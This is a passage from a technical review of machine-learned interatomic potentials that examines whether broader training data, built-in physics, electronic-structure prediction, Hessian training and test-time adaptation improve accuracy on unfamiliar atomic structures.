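For vibrations, adding OMat24 to the training data did not always reduce softening. The OAM version of eSEN was softer than the version trained without OMat24, although the version trained only on OMat24 showed no softening. For GRACE and SevenNet, the OAM versions were moderately less soft than the MPtrj versions. Barroso-Luque and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on relaxations brings some of the softening back. Creed and colleagues write that OMat24 resolved the problem, which is true of models trained on it alone but overstates the improvement for some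 of the fine-tuned ones.

The poor predictions of vibrations are surprising, because vibrations depend on the curvature of the energy surface at a minimum, which is where relaxations end. A likely reason is that a relaxation approaches the minimum along a single path, while the curvature has to be right in every direction. Rattled structures surround the minimum more evenly.

Developers fine-tune despite this side effect because the datasets use slightly different DFT settings. For 423 compounds, the formation energies computed with the two settings differ by 13.5 meV per atom on average. In Matbench Discovery, a leading benchmark that uses Materials Project settings, models predict how far a crystal's energy lies above that of the most stable competing materials. The best OAM model has an average error of 18 meV per atom on this task, so the discrepancy between settings is large by comparison.

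In its results, broader data also reduced typical errors much more than the largest ones. A small EquiformerV2 trained on MPtrj alone had an MAE of 42 meV per atom and an RMSE of 87. After pretraining on OMat24 and fine-tuning on the same MPtrj data, the MAE was 26 and the RMSE 81. The average error fell by 38%, but the RMSE, which large errors dominate, fell by only 7%. Some of those large errors may come from the labels, since DFT can settle into different magnetic states for the same crystal. Pretraining on a set of catalyst structures instead of OMat24 gave an MAE of 33 and an RMSE of 80, so even distorted structures from another field helped.

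### Does the error on new structures fall as well?

Error on structures like the training data falls predictably with scale, but the scaling curves described here don't cover unfamiliar structures. *A Graph Neural Network for the Era of Large Atomistic Models* (2025) finds that validation error on OMat24 follows a power law in model size, dataset size and compute, and *UMA* fits a similar law for its own training data. *Scaling Laws of Graph Neural Networks for Atomistic Materials Modeling* (2025) tests networks with 100,000 to two billion parameters and finds that extra data helped more than extra parameters once both were large.

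OMat24 has test sets for new compositions and new combinations of elements, but they are too easy to show whether more and broader training data solves the problem. The largest EquiformerV2 had an energy error of 9.8 meV per atom on a random test set, 9.7 on new compositions and 8.4 on new element combinations. The error rose to 14.6 only on a fourth set, which holds out whole types of crystal structure. As with the held-out elements and symmetries that Li and colleagues examined, materials labelled as new were not necessarily outside the region covered by the training data.

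OMol25 gives better evidence. Its six main test sets depart from the training data in different ways. Levine and colleagues trained the same networks on about 4 million structures and on the full set, which at that stage held about 100 million. The table shows force errors (MAE, in meV/Å) for two sizes of eSEN, with 6.3 and 50.7 million parameters. The last two columns give the reduction in error from 25 times as much data and from eight times as many parameters.

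| Test set | Medium model, 4 million structures | Medium model, full set | Small model, full set | Gain from data | Gain from size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compositions | 6.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 29% | 52% |
| New anions in electrolytes | 8.2 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 32% | 50% |
| New metal–ligand pairs | 12.1 | 8.7 | 17.3 | 29% | 50% |
| Metals in proteins | 12.1 | 9.1 | 15.2 | 25% | 40% |
| Metal complexes from experiment | 19.1 | 14.3 | 23.4 | 25% | 39% |
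| New reactions | 43.8 | 32.1 | 52.0 | 27% | 38% |

More data reduced the error by about the same fraction everywhere, including on reactions. This supports the case for more data, since the errors in the lower rows would not have changed if extrapolation never improved. But the error on new reactions is still more than seven times the error on new compositions, although part of that ratio must come from the larger forces in reacting molecules. Making the model larger helped most on the test sets where errors were already small.

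Error also falls slowly as training data is added. A 28% reduction for 25 times the data corresponds to an error that falls as the 0.1 power of the dataset size. If that trend continued, halving the error would take roughly a thousand times as many structures, and nobody is going to compute 100 billion structures at this level of DFT. However, the trend is estimated from only two points, and better-chosen data could reduce the error more.

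One of UMA's training datasets, on molecules bound to catalyst surfaces, allows another comparison because it has both a familiar test set and one in which both the molecule and the surface are new. Two older networks trained on catalysts alone had binding-energy errors about 2.1 times as large on the new set as on the familiar one. *UMA* reports a ratio of 1.3 to 1.4 for its own models. Broad training apparently narrowed the gap for binding energies, although the models also differ in architecture. For forces, the ratio was about 1.4 for the older networks and 1.3 for the UMA models.

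A larger model can reduce the error on new structures about as much as on familiar ones, or not at all. The medium UMA model, which has about eight times as many active parameters as the small one, had a 38% lower binding-energy error on familiar catalysts and a 34% lower error on new ones. But on metal–organic frameworks with new building blocks or new connections between them, the binding-energy error was 290 meV for the small model, 294 meV for the medium one, and 303 meV for the updated small model, version 1.2. All three errors are about three times the 100 meV that the developers regard as useful in practice.

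### More data or better data?

Creed and colleagues consider it well supported that more data generally helps, with two conditions. First, the model has to be large and flexible enough. As the amount of training data from Alexandria grew, the accuracy of the graph network ALIGNN levelled off, while MACE and M3GNet kept improving. Second, the data have to contain something new. MatPES has 400,000 structures, which its developers selected to be representative. Models trained on it matched or outperformed models trained on OMat24, which is about 250 times larger.

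The review considers scaling laws for learned potentials under-explored compared with those for language models. It leaves open whether built-in physical knowledge will remain useful at very large scale, and whether mixing fast and slow reference calculations will still save computation there. It concludes that most successes of present foundation models "still reflect sophisticated interpolation over broad datasets".

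### How fine-tuning loses breadth

Even a broad model usually needs some fine-tuning for a specific problem, and this can undo part of what pretraining achieved. Fine-tuning MatterSim on high-pressure data made it less accurate at ambient pressure, and fine-tuning MACE-MP-0 improved its accuracy only on the molecules used for fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning can make a pretrained model less accurate on inputs unlike the new examples, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and pretraining has set both weights to 1. For the new task the correct weights are 1.2 and 1, but x₁ equals x₂ in every new example. For example, the input (1, 1) has the label 2.2. Because the two inputs are always equal, both weights get the same gradient and move to 1.1, which fits every new example exactly. For the input (0, 1), the pretrained model correctly predicted 1, but the fine-tuned model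 predicts 1.1, an error that the loss on the new data does not penalise.

If a single old example, (0, 1) with the label 1, stays in the training set, only the weights 1.2 and 1 fit both examples. The model is then right everywhere, including at (1, 0), which is in neither dataset.

*Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to DPA-3.1-3M, a graph network pretrained on energies and forces from 31 datasets. The method attaches two output layers, called heads, to the pretrained network. One head learns the new property while the other keeps predicting energies and forces for one of the pretraining datasets. Training on both tasks adjusts the shared part of the network, so a change that helps the new task but ruins the old one raises the total loss.

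The new tasks were properties of molecules and materials, such as dipole moments, so the study is only indirect evidence about energy surfaces. For molecules, the researchers used the split from *BOOM*, which holds out molecules with extreme property values. The table shows results, averaged over eight properties, for three ways of adapting the model and for training the same network from scratch.

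| Method | Error on ordinary molecules | Error on extreme molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of all parameters | 17.8% lower | 5.6% lower |
| Frozen network, new head only | 37% higher | 7.8% lower |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | 17.3% lower | 17.1% lower |

With ordinary fine-tuning, most of the benefit of pretraining disappeared on extreme molecules. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to representation collapse, in which the network loses distinctions it had learned earlier. For instance, its internal features for nitrogen and oxygen atoms began to overlap. For one property, they also measured how far fine-tuning moved the distribution of features from its pretrained position. Ordinary fine-tuning moved it by 3.8 for ordinary molecules and 6.5 for extreme ones, while multi-task fine-tuning moved it by 1.5 and 2.0.

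The method gives equal percentage gains on ordinary and extreme molecules, which is what the researchers mean when they say it closes the generalisation gap. Its errors are still 1.7 to 7.5 times as large on the extreme molecules. For the dipole moment, multi-task fine-tuning was no better than training from scratch on the extreme molecules, and the frozen network did best. Across three materials datasets, the method's average error was 7.8% lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning.

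A network that started from random weights but was trained on both tasks did better on extreme molecules than a pretrained network with ordinary fine-tuning, so continued exposure to energies and forces matters as much as protecting the old weights. The choice of old data also matters. Replacing SPICE2, a set of mostly organic molecules, with OMat24, a broad dataset from a different field, raised the error on extreme molecules by 20%, which made the method worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

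The same method might prevent softening from returning if a model kept training on OMat24 while it learned from relaxations. Creed and colleagues report that fine-tuning with several heads has let learned potentials learn from new kinds of data without a catastrophic loss of accuracy on the old data, but the softening measurements do not include a model fine-tuned this way.

### The case against coverage

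Chemistry allows far more combinations of atoms than anyone can calculate. There are 377 million ways to choose six of the 83 elements in OMol25, which is more than twice the number of structures in the dataset, and that is before deciding how many atoms of each element to use or where to put them.

Training gives little weight to rare cases even when the data includes them. Lee and Dieng count 45 elements among the two-atom systems in OMol25, but these systems made up only about 0.06% of the training structures. If they were spread evenly over the 1,035 possible pairs of elements, each pair would have about 60 structures to cover all its bond lengths, charges and spins. This makes the kinks that Lee and Dieng found in the curves for such molecules less surprising. Advocates of more data can fairly reply that the coverage was thin and that more coverage fixed the problem. For instance, adding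 two-atom data to UMA's training removed almost all of the error on these curves.

But that reply supports the sceptics' main point. The model learned two-atom molecules from examples of them, and Tuga-FF learned compressed crystals the same way. Neither result shows that the new data would improve predictions for other kinds of structure still missing from the training set. Broader data may extend the range in which a model is accurate without improving its predictions outside that range. Lee and Dieng suspect that large models "risk acting solely as data-driven interpolators". More data of the wrong kind can even increase errors, as it did for the fluorine compounds when the training set grew.

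Some errors also have little to do with coverage. One OMol25 test checks the predicted change in energy as the molecules in a cluster move apart. Training the medium eSEN on 25 times as much data cut the error by 31% when the molecules were within the model's cutoff of about 6 Å. Beyond that distance, the model passes no information between the molecules, and the error stayed at about 110 meV. Larger models reduced the error in the energy difference between spin states by only about a quarter, and Levine and colleagues conclude that a larger model alone will not be enough.

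### Evidence that could decide between the two views

Broader training data may only move the boundary of the region where a model is accurate, or it may teach the model something more general. Both views predict a lower error on a fixed test set, so most published comparisons cannot distinguish them. Researchers could do so by comparing two models on structures that are equally unfamiliar to both. They would train the same network on a narrow dataset and on a broad one of equal size, then plot each model's error against the local density of its training points, using the same representation for both. If breadth only moves the boundary, the two curves should coincide, because accuracy would depend on how many similar examples the model has seen. If broad training teaches something more general, the broad model should be more accurate at the same low density.

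Pressure would suit such a test because it can be increased in steps. One network could train on crystals compressed up to 50 GPa and another on the same number of crystals compressed up to 150 GPa. The test would measure each network's errors, relative to the size of the forces, on crystals at twice its maximum training pressure. Repeating the test with several model sizes would show whether larger networks extrapolate further or only fit the training range more closely.

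Developers of a foundation model have trouble finding test structures unlike its training data. To create such a test, they would have to leave a whole family of structures out of pretraining, which would make the released model less useful. OMol25 leaves metal-containing proteins out of its training set, but that set includes both metal complexes and metal-free proteins, so even this test partly measures how well a model recombines familiar parts.

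## Do built-in physics and different training help?

Nobody can foresee every structure a simulation will reach, so some researchers try to improve predictions for structures far from any training data. They build a physical formula into the model, have the model predict the state of the electrons and then compute the energy from that state, or change how the model is trained.

### A bond formula with learned parts

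In the 1980s, Abell and Tersoff described the energy of a bond between two atoms as

V = f(r) [V_R(r) − b V_A(r)]

where V_R is a repulsion and V_A an attraction, both of which decay with the distance r, and f falls to zero at the cutoff. The bond order b measures how much other neighbours weaken the bond. An atom has only a few electrons to share, so each of its bonds gets weaker as their number grows. Abell approximated this as b = Z^(−δ), where Z is the number of neighbours and δ a positive constant.

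The Morse bond from the earlier examples is a special case. Its energy relative to separate atoms is V = 4.5s² − 9bs, with s = exp(−2(r − 1)) and b = 1. For other values of b, the minimum lies at s = b and the bond strength is 4.5b² eV. With four neighbours and δ = 0.5, b is 0.5, so the bond lengthens from 1.0 to 1.35 Å and weakens from 4.5 to 1.1 eV.

Kohata keeps this formula and fits its parts to DFT data. Training sets five constants in V_R and V_A for each pair of elements. It also sets the weights that turn the distances and angles of the surrounding atoms into a list of numbers describing the bond's environment. A fixed expression converts the overall size z of this list into the bond order:

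b = (1 + z)^(−σ) + a learned correction

where σ is a learned constant of at least 1. For an isolated pair of atoms, z is 0 and b is 1. As more neighbours crowd in, z grows and b tends to 0. The correction vanishes in both limits. Between them the potential is flexible, with 22,193 adjustable parameters in the version for silicon.

The model's energy follows the data near the training structures and the formula beyond them. The repulsive term V_R contains a term in 1/r, so with positive constants it grows without limit as two atoms merge. The attractive term V_A stays finite and b is bounded, so repulsion always dominates at short range. When the atoms separate, both terms fade smoothly to zero. Xu and colleagues call this approach algorithmic alignment, and here the non-linear step comes from chemistry.

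In a first test, Kohata trained the potential on only 302 structures of graphene and diamond, then stretched and compressed several carbon crystals. For graphene, diamond and bc8, another carbon crystal, its energy curves outside the training range were closer to DFT than those of two general-purpose potentials. For simple cubic and face-centred cubic crystals, which were absent from the training set, the curves were smooth but their minima were wrong. The approximate feature in the Morse example also gave a sensible shape but inaccurate values.

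### Silicon and carbon far from the training data

On silicon structures similar to the training data, the physical formula gives no clear advantage. Kohata trained a model using the formula on 2,475 structures and found a force RMSE of 76 meV/Å, compared with 78 for an ACE potential and 83 for GAP. Its energy error was between those of the other two.

The bond-order potentials outperformed GAP and ACE in a search over random structures. Kohata placed eight silicon atoms at random in each of 2,000 randomly shaped cells and relaxed every structure to an energy minimum. Diamond should have the lowest energy, but GAP gave lower energies to very sparse structures in which all atoms were more than 3.6 Å apart, and ACE gave lower energies to very dense ones. All four bond-order potentials, trained from different random starting weights, gave diamond the lowest energy. They also had lower errors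 than GAP and ACE on the 277,536 structures produced during DFT relaxations.

Kohata trained a bond-order potential for carbon on 17,293 structures and tested it by simulating the liquid at pressures of 50, 500 and 1,000 GPa and temperatures of 7,000 to 9,000 K. The potential remained stable and reproduced the distances and angles of the DFT simulations at all three pressures. An ACE potential made from the same dataset worked at 50 GPa, but its simulation cell collapsed above 300 GPa. The training set included carbon atoms as little as 0.6 Å apart, so the bond-order potential did not have to extrapolate the repulsion between two atoms. But the set lacked examples of dense liquids, in which many atoms are close together at once.

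Kohata suggests several reasons for these results, including the limits on the bond order and the exponential functions of distance, which do not oscillate. Kohata did not remove these features one at a time, so the study can't show which matters most.

### The bond-order potential on 3BPA

On the temperature benchmark with the flexible molecule 3BPA, the bond-order potential has force errors of 25.0, 52.3 and 118.1 meV/Å at 300, 600 and 1200 K. Linear ACE is about as accurate at 300 K, but its error at 1200 K is 187.0 meV/Å. It matches the bond-order potential at 1200 K only when its training data include high-temperature structures.

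The energies are less accurate than linear ACE's at 300 and 600 K (an error of 30.0 meV against 24.0 meV at 600 K) and more accurate only at 1200 K (69.6 meV against 85.3 meV).

MACE is still much more accurate than the bond-order potential at every temperature, and CACE, another message-passing network without a bond formula, has a force error of 113.8 meV/Å at 1200 K. Built-in chemistry therefore slows the growth of the error, but a more expressive general-purpose network can start with a much lower error and remain more accurate. Kohata did not try the normalisation that made a large difference for BOTNet on this benchmark, so the bond-order potential may have room to improve.

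The comparison also depends on computing time. A simpler version of the potential describes a bond's surroundings only through the angles that each neighbour makes with the bond. It can't distinguish some arrangements of the neighbours around the bond, and its error on random arrangements of one carbon and four hydrogen atoms stopped falling as the training set grew. Adding the angles between neighbours solved this, but on water it increased the time per atom per step from 0.9 to 9.3 milliseconds on one processor core. Kohata used this slower version for 3BPA. The code is not yet optimised, and the potential leaves out long-range interactions and any explicit dependence of the bond order on dihedral angles.

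### Pretraining on a crude potential

A gentler way to add physics is to let a standard network imitate a simple physical potential before it sees any DFT labels. Zheng and Fung (2026) do this in *Improving Reliability of Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials with Physics-Informed Pretraining*. They use the embedded atom method, in which the energy is

E = Σᵢ F(ρᵢ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ V(rᵢⱼ) + a constant for each atom.

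Here ρᵢ is an approximate electron density at atom i, calculated as a sum of decaying exponentials from its neighbours. F is a quadratic function that gives the energy of placing the atom in that density, and V is a Morse potential for each pair of atoms. The researchers first fit the formula's parameters to the DFT data, then use the formula to label structures for pretraining. Finally, they fine-tune the pretrained model on the DFT labels as usual.

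Two networks trained on silica without pretraining illustrate why pretraining could help. Their energy curves for pairs of atoms are unphysical below 1 Å, where the fitted physical potential has a smooth repulsive wall, and one network's curves are also unphysical above 6 Å. Zheng and Fung tested three networks (CGCNN, M3GNet and TorchMD-NET) on phosphorus, silica and a set of battery-type crystals containing lithium, manganese, oxygen and phosphorus. Pretraining consistently improved the accuracy and stability of simulations.

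Unlike the bond-order formula, this method offers no guarantees. It gives the network a better starting point, but fine-tuning can distort the repulsive wall if the DFT data contain no short distances. However, the method works with existing architectures and adds no computation when the model is in use.

### Predicting the electrons

The energy of a molecule comes from its electrons and nuclei, so a model could predict the state of the electrons, from which the energy can be calculated using quantum mechanics. DFT programs describe that state with a density matrix P, a table of numbers that encodes where the electrons are. A second table, the Hamiltonian H, describes the energy of an electron in the field of the nuclei and the other electrons.

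The tables H and P determine each other. The solutions of H are called orbitals, and filling the lowest-energy ones with electrons gives P. H in turn depends on P because electrons repel each other. The program therefore guesses P, builds H, computes a new P, and repeats the last two steps until P stops changing. Chemists call the result self-consistent. Building H takes most of the time in each round.

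In *Physics-Aligned Electronic Ground-State Learning Improves Generalization*, Eberhard, Kainz and colleagues (2026) train networks to predict one of the two tables directly from the atomic positions. A DFT program then builds H once and computes the energy with the usual formula.

The formula leaves less for the network to learn because it already contains the repulsion between nuclei and the forces between distant charges, which a short-range learned potential leaves out. It also fixes how much each element contributes to the total energy, which rules out the ambiguity between carbon and hydrogen energies that caused the offsets in the alkane study.

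### Restricting the model to valid answers

A valid density matrix must satisfy conditions that most tables of numbers do not. In the molecules studied here, each orbital holds either two electrons or none, and the orbitals together must hold all of the molecule's electrons. In a suitable basis, these conditions on the density matrix P become P² = P and a fixed sum along its diagonal.

With two basis functions and one pair of electrons, every valid table has the form

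| | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | cos²θ | sin θ cos θ |
| Function 2 | sin θ cos θ | sin²θ |

so a single angle θ replaces three independent entries. Restricting the model to such tables also makes the energy less sensitive to errors. The true θ gives the lowest energy, and near a minimum the energy changes with the square of the displacement. If H is fixed, an error of 0.1 radians raises the energy by about 1% of the cost of moving both electrons to the upper orbital. An error of 0.01 radians raises it by only 0.01% of that cost. A table that violates the conditions has no such protection, and its energy error grows in direct proportion to the error in the table.

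Eberhard and colleagues call their constrained density models GROOT. One version rotates a valid starting guess into the prediction. The other predicts an arbitrary table and replaces it with the nearest valid one, in both training and use. Their method for Hamiltonians, ROCKET, removes unnecessary requirements from the loss. For example, the loss doesn't penalise adding the same constant to every orbital energy, because this leaves the electrons where they are. They also measure all errors in a basis of independent functions, because the usual basis functions overlap, and equally large errors in two entries can then have very different physical effects.

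### From 150 electrons to 660

The main test concerned molecular size. The researchers trained the models on drug-like molecules with at most 150 electrons from the QMugs dataset, then tested them on 2,500 molecules with up to 660 electrons. The mean energy error was 0.21 millihartree (5.7 meV) for the second version of GROOT and 0.56 millihartree (15 meV) for ROCKET. These errors are 14 and 5 times lower, respectively, than the error of the best learned potential in the comparison, and well below the 43 meV threshold for chemical accuracy.

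The learned potentials in this comparison were trained only on energies. Eberhard and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the reference calculations take equal amounts of computation, but most developers also train on forces, which take little extra computation. The electronic models also get far more information from each calculation, because it produces a whole table of numbers for each molecule.

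A second test included potentials trained on forces. The models were trained on molecules from QM9 with at most 20 atoms and tested on QM40, which contains molecules up to four times as large. Both versions of GROOT had energy errors below half of chemical accuracy for 98% of the test molecules, and the electronic models' energies were about ten times as accurate as those of any learned potential. But force-trained NequIP and MACE predicted forces better than any electronic model. This is a serious disadvantage for the electronic models in molecular dynamics, which uses forces to move the atoms.

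The electronic models also did well when a molecule changed shape. Without training on 3BPA, they predicted how its energy varies as two of its bonds rotate, with the third dihedral angle fixed at 120°. After the researchers removed a constant offset, ROCKET had an error of 2.9 meV, and a density model without the GROOT constraint had an error of 0.2 meV. PaiNN, NequIP and MACE, trained on the same molecules as the electronic models but only on their energies, had errors of about 31 meV.

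### A check against the equations

An electronic model's prediction can be checked for self-consistency, unlike that of an ordinary learned potential. If the predicted density matrix P is self-consistent, the Hamiltonian H built from it satisfies HP = PH, so the size of HP − PH measures how far P is from self-consistency. Eberhard and colleagues reject a prediction if this quantity, scaled for the number of electrons, exceeds a threshold that they estimated from a small set of large molecules.

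In the QMugs test, GROOT's check rejected fewer than 0.4% of the second version's predictions, and the mean error on the rest was 0.07 millihartree (1.9 meV). The check was even more useful for the first version, where rejecting 1.1% of the molecules reduced the mean error from 36.8 to 0.07 millihartree. These figures imply an average error of about 90 eV on the rejected molecules.

This check uses the equations that define the reference energy, which ensembles and distance measures don't. It still doesn't give a strict bound on the error, and users have to set the threshold from experience.

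The check also showed that the models trained on QM9 failed on the larger QMugs molecules. GROOT and ROCKET rejected more than 60% of their predictions, and even the accepted ones had errors of 0.2 to 0.4 eV in the energy computed directly from the predicted density. The success on 660 electrons therefore depended on training molecules that were fairly large and varied. As with the alkanes, a model can extrapolate to much larger molecules once the training set contains the relevant molecular fragments.

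A model that fails the check can be trained further on the same equations. Self-consistency training adjusts the network so that its predictions for new molecules come closer to satisfying them, without using finished DFT calculations as labels. Eberhard and colleagues applied this to structures along reaction paths from Transition1x, a kind of chemistry absent from QMugs. Afterwards, GROOT and ROCKET had mean energy errors of 0.66 and 0.74 millihartree (18 and 20 meV) and rejected fewer than 1% of their predictions.

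All this takes more computation than an ordinary learned potential, especially for large molecules, but less than a full DFT calculation. The models may be most useful for producing training data. When a prediction fails the check, a DFT program can use it as a starting guess and finish the calculation. In the QM40 test, DFT calculations needed about a third fewer rounds when they started from GROOT's guesses instead of a standard guess. The tests cover only molecules with paired electrons, one functional and one basis set.

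### Training on curvature

A potential can also learn more from each structure if the loss includes the Hessian, which describes how the energy surface curves in every direction. For ethanol, the Hessian adds 378 independent numbers to the energy and 27 force components.

Second derivatives matter most at minima and transition states, where all forces are zero. Suppose a bond's energy near its minimum is E = 15x², with x in ångströms and E in eV. At x = 0 both the energy and the force are zero. A flat line fits both values exactly, but its force at x = 0.1 is wrong by 3 eV/Å. Adding the second derivative at x = 0, which is 30 eV/Å², to the training data rules out the flat line.

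*Does Hessian Data Improve the Performance of Machine Learning Potentials?* tests this with the ANI network. The network is trained on about 35,000 reactants, products and transition states, so all the forces in its training data are close to zero. The table gives the force RMSE in eV/Å on structures increasingly far from these.

| Test structures | Energies and forces | Energies, forces and Hessians |
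|---|---|---|
| New reactants, products and transition states | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Structures along reaction paths | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Distorted structures around those paths | 1.15 | 0.58 |

Training with Hessians made force predictions slightly less accurate on structures like the training data, but on distorted structures it halved the force error and reduced the energy error by 38%. The researchers attribute the slightly worse forces to overfitting by the model trained without Hessians. An energy surface that is too flat does well on that test because the correct force is always zero.

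The researchers also ran simulations of ten small molecules, raising the temperature by 5 K every 5 picoseconds until a bond became far too long or too short. With Hessian training, the simulations of every molecule except azobenzene stayed stable past 500 K. The models trained on energies and forces generally failed at much lower temperatures, and on this test they were about as unstable as models trained on energies alone.

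Training with Hessians took about 25 times as long per pass through the data as training without them. But with 2% of the data, it gave lower energy errors on distorted structures than training without Hessians did with 80%. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, the Hessian training in this comparison would take about 60% as long for the same number of passes. The reference program must also calculate the Hessians, which takes a lot of computing for large molecules.

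Training on Hessians should help most when the training set contains only stationary points. Forces on slightly displaced structures also give information about curvature, because they show how the slope changes, so a training set that includes such structures already contains much of the same information. The study doesn't compare training on Hessians with training on displaced structures for the same amount of computation.

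### Flat minima

Even with the same data and loss, training can arrive at different sets of weights. Some lie in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply, and others lie in a broad one. Many researchers suspect that broad valleys generalise better. The loss on new data has its minimum at slightly different weights. If the loss rises by ½hδ² at a distance δ from its minimum, then shifting the minimum by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss in a narrow valley with h = 100, but only 0.005 in a broad one with h = 1.

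Vita and Schwalbe-Koda (2023), in *Data efficiency and extrapolation trends in neural network interatomic potentials*, used only the training set to measure how flat the loss is around the trained weights of NequIP and MACE networks on 3BPA. Networks with a flatter loss had lower errors outside the training distribution and more stable simulations. Among accurate models, ordinary test error did not predict stability. The optimiser, the balance between energies and forces in the loss, and the normalisation of the data all changed the flatness. The effect of normalisation on flatness may help explain why normalisation mattered so much for BOTNet at 1200 K.

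Flatness is hard to define because networks that compute the same function can differ in flatness. In the small network w₂ max(0, w₁x), the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 give the same function as w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, but the output is ten times as sensitive to w₂ in the second case. A flatness measure can therefore rank similar networks more reliably than very different ones. Even when flatness correlates with accuracy, this doesn't prove that flatness improves accuracy. A more direct test is to train for flatness. Zheng and Fung cite work by Ibayashi and colleagues that does this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which penalises the highest loss found within a small step of the current weights.

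### A different cutoff for each molecule

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan make changes after training, when the new molecule is known. Their simpler method, radius refinement, assumes that a network performs badly on a molecule partly because its graph has an unfamiliar pattern of connections. The cutoff determines that pattern, so a different cutoff may make the graph more familiar. The method has four steps:

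1. Build the molecule's graph with each of about ten cutoffs.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of each graph's Laplacian.
3. Choose the cutoff that gives the smallest spectral distance from the average training graph.
4. Adjust the function that fades out messages so that it reaches zero at the new cutoff, then predict as usual.

The earlier example of the spectral distance had three atoms in a straight row, 3 Å apart. If the training graphs are mostly triangles, the method raises the cutoff from 5 Å to above 6 Å. The end atoms then become neighbours, so the graph becomes a triangle and the spectral distance falls from 0.5 to zero.

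The atoms haven't moved, but the network now receives an edge longer than any in its training data, so the method can replace one kind of shift with another. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan argue that a well-trained network should handle this, because it receives each edge's length as input and the training data contain many lengths. They kept the cutoff fixed during a simulation, and the total energy stayed nearly constant over 10 picoseconds.

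On 10,000 new molecules from SPICEv2, radius refinement lowered the mean absolute force error of MACE-OFF from 26.75 to 26.0 meV/Å (about 3%). Most molecules improved only slightly and a few improved a lot. The method takes little compute and needs no labels, but correcting unfamiliar connectivity lowered the average error so little that the connectivity itself can explain only a small part of it.

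### Updating the network for a new molecule

Their second method, test-time training, uses a cheap approximate model called the prior. The network has a shared part that converts a structure into features and two output layers, or heads. One head predicts the prior's energies and forces, and the other predicts the DFT values. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train the shared part and the prior head on labels from the prior.
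2. Freeze the shared part and train the DFT head on DFT labels.
3. For a new molecule, label some structures with the prior and update the shared part until the prior head predicts those labels better. The prior head itself stays fixed.
4. Predict the DFT energies and forces with the updated shared part and the DFT head.

Freezing in the second step forces the DFT head to use features that are also useful for predicting the prior. Otherwise, an update that helps one head could make the other less accurate.

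A model with one feature φ shows when this works. Suppose the prior head predicts φ and the DFT head predicts 1.2φ. For a new molecule, φ is 2 but the prior's label is 3, so the update changes φ to 3 and the DFT prediction rises from 2.4 to 3.6. This reduces the error from 1.1 to 0.1 if the true value is 3.5, but increases it from 0.2 to 1.4 if the true value is 2.2. The update helps when both heads are wrong in the same direction and use the feature in a similar way. Kreiman and Krishnapriyan prove for a linear model that such inputs always exist when the prior is a simple repulsive formula. Two atoms that nearly touch are an example, because the model underestimates both the prior energy and the DFT energy.

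On SPICEv2, test-time training lowered the force error of a GemNet-T network by 13%, from 22.9 to 19.9 meV/Å. The error on familiar molecules was 12.9 meV/Å, so the method closed 30% of the gap between unfamiliar and familiar molecules. The prior was much less accurate than the network, with an average error of about 62 meV/Å.

A more extreme test used a GemNet-dT network trained only on aspirin, benzene and uracil. It could not simulate naphthalene or toluene stably, even with time steps 5,000 times shorter than normal. After test-time training, it simulated both stably, and the distances between atoms had nearly the right distribution. The prior alone also gave stable simulations, but with less accurate distances.

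These results still required a small number of reference labels to train the prior. The prior was sGDML, the kernel method that compares whole molecules, which has to be trained separately for each molecule. This took about 20 labelled structures per molecule for SPICEv2, and 15 were enough for good results on naphthalene. Fine-tuning the network directly on those 15 worked less well because it overfitted. A semi-empirical prior needs no DFT labels, but its average force error on SPICEv2 is about 200 meV/Å. The updates also take extra computing time for each new molecule, although little compared with a simulation.

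Test-time training is more useful as preparation for fine-tuning. GemNet-T normally needed half of the SPICEv2 data to reach an error of 12.9 meV/Å on the new molecules, but only 5% after test-time training.

### Poorly trained or incapable?

Kreiman and Krishnapriyan conclude that learned potentials are becoming expressive enough to model diverse chemistry but "are not being effectively trained to do so". The fine-tuning result supports the point about expressiveness, because the same architecture reached its usual accuracy on the new molecules once it had enough data from them. Its size and design were therefore not the obstacle.

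A network may be able to represent the right surface even though its training data don't contain enough information to find it. Test-time training adds information from the prior, and Hessian training adds second derivatives, so neither shows that better training on the original data would have been enough. Test-time training also produces a new set of weights for each system, so it doesn't show whether one set could work for all systems.

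Experiments that keep the data and the network's capacity the same give better evidence. BOTNet's normalisation and the study of flat minima both show that training choices alone can considerably change the error on unfamiliar structures, so current training leaves some of the information in the data unused. But even with the better normalisation, BOTNet's error at 1200 K was seven times its error at 300 K, and 70% of the gap on SPICEv2 remained after test-time training.
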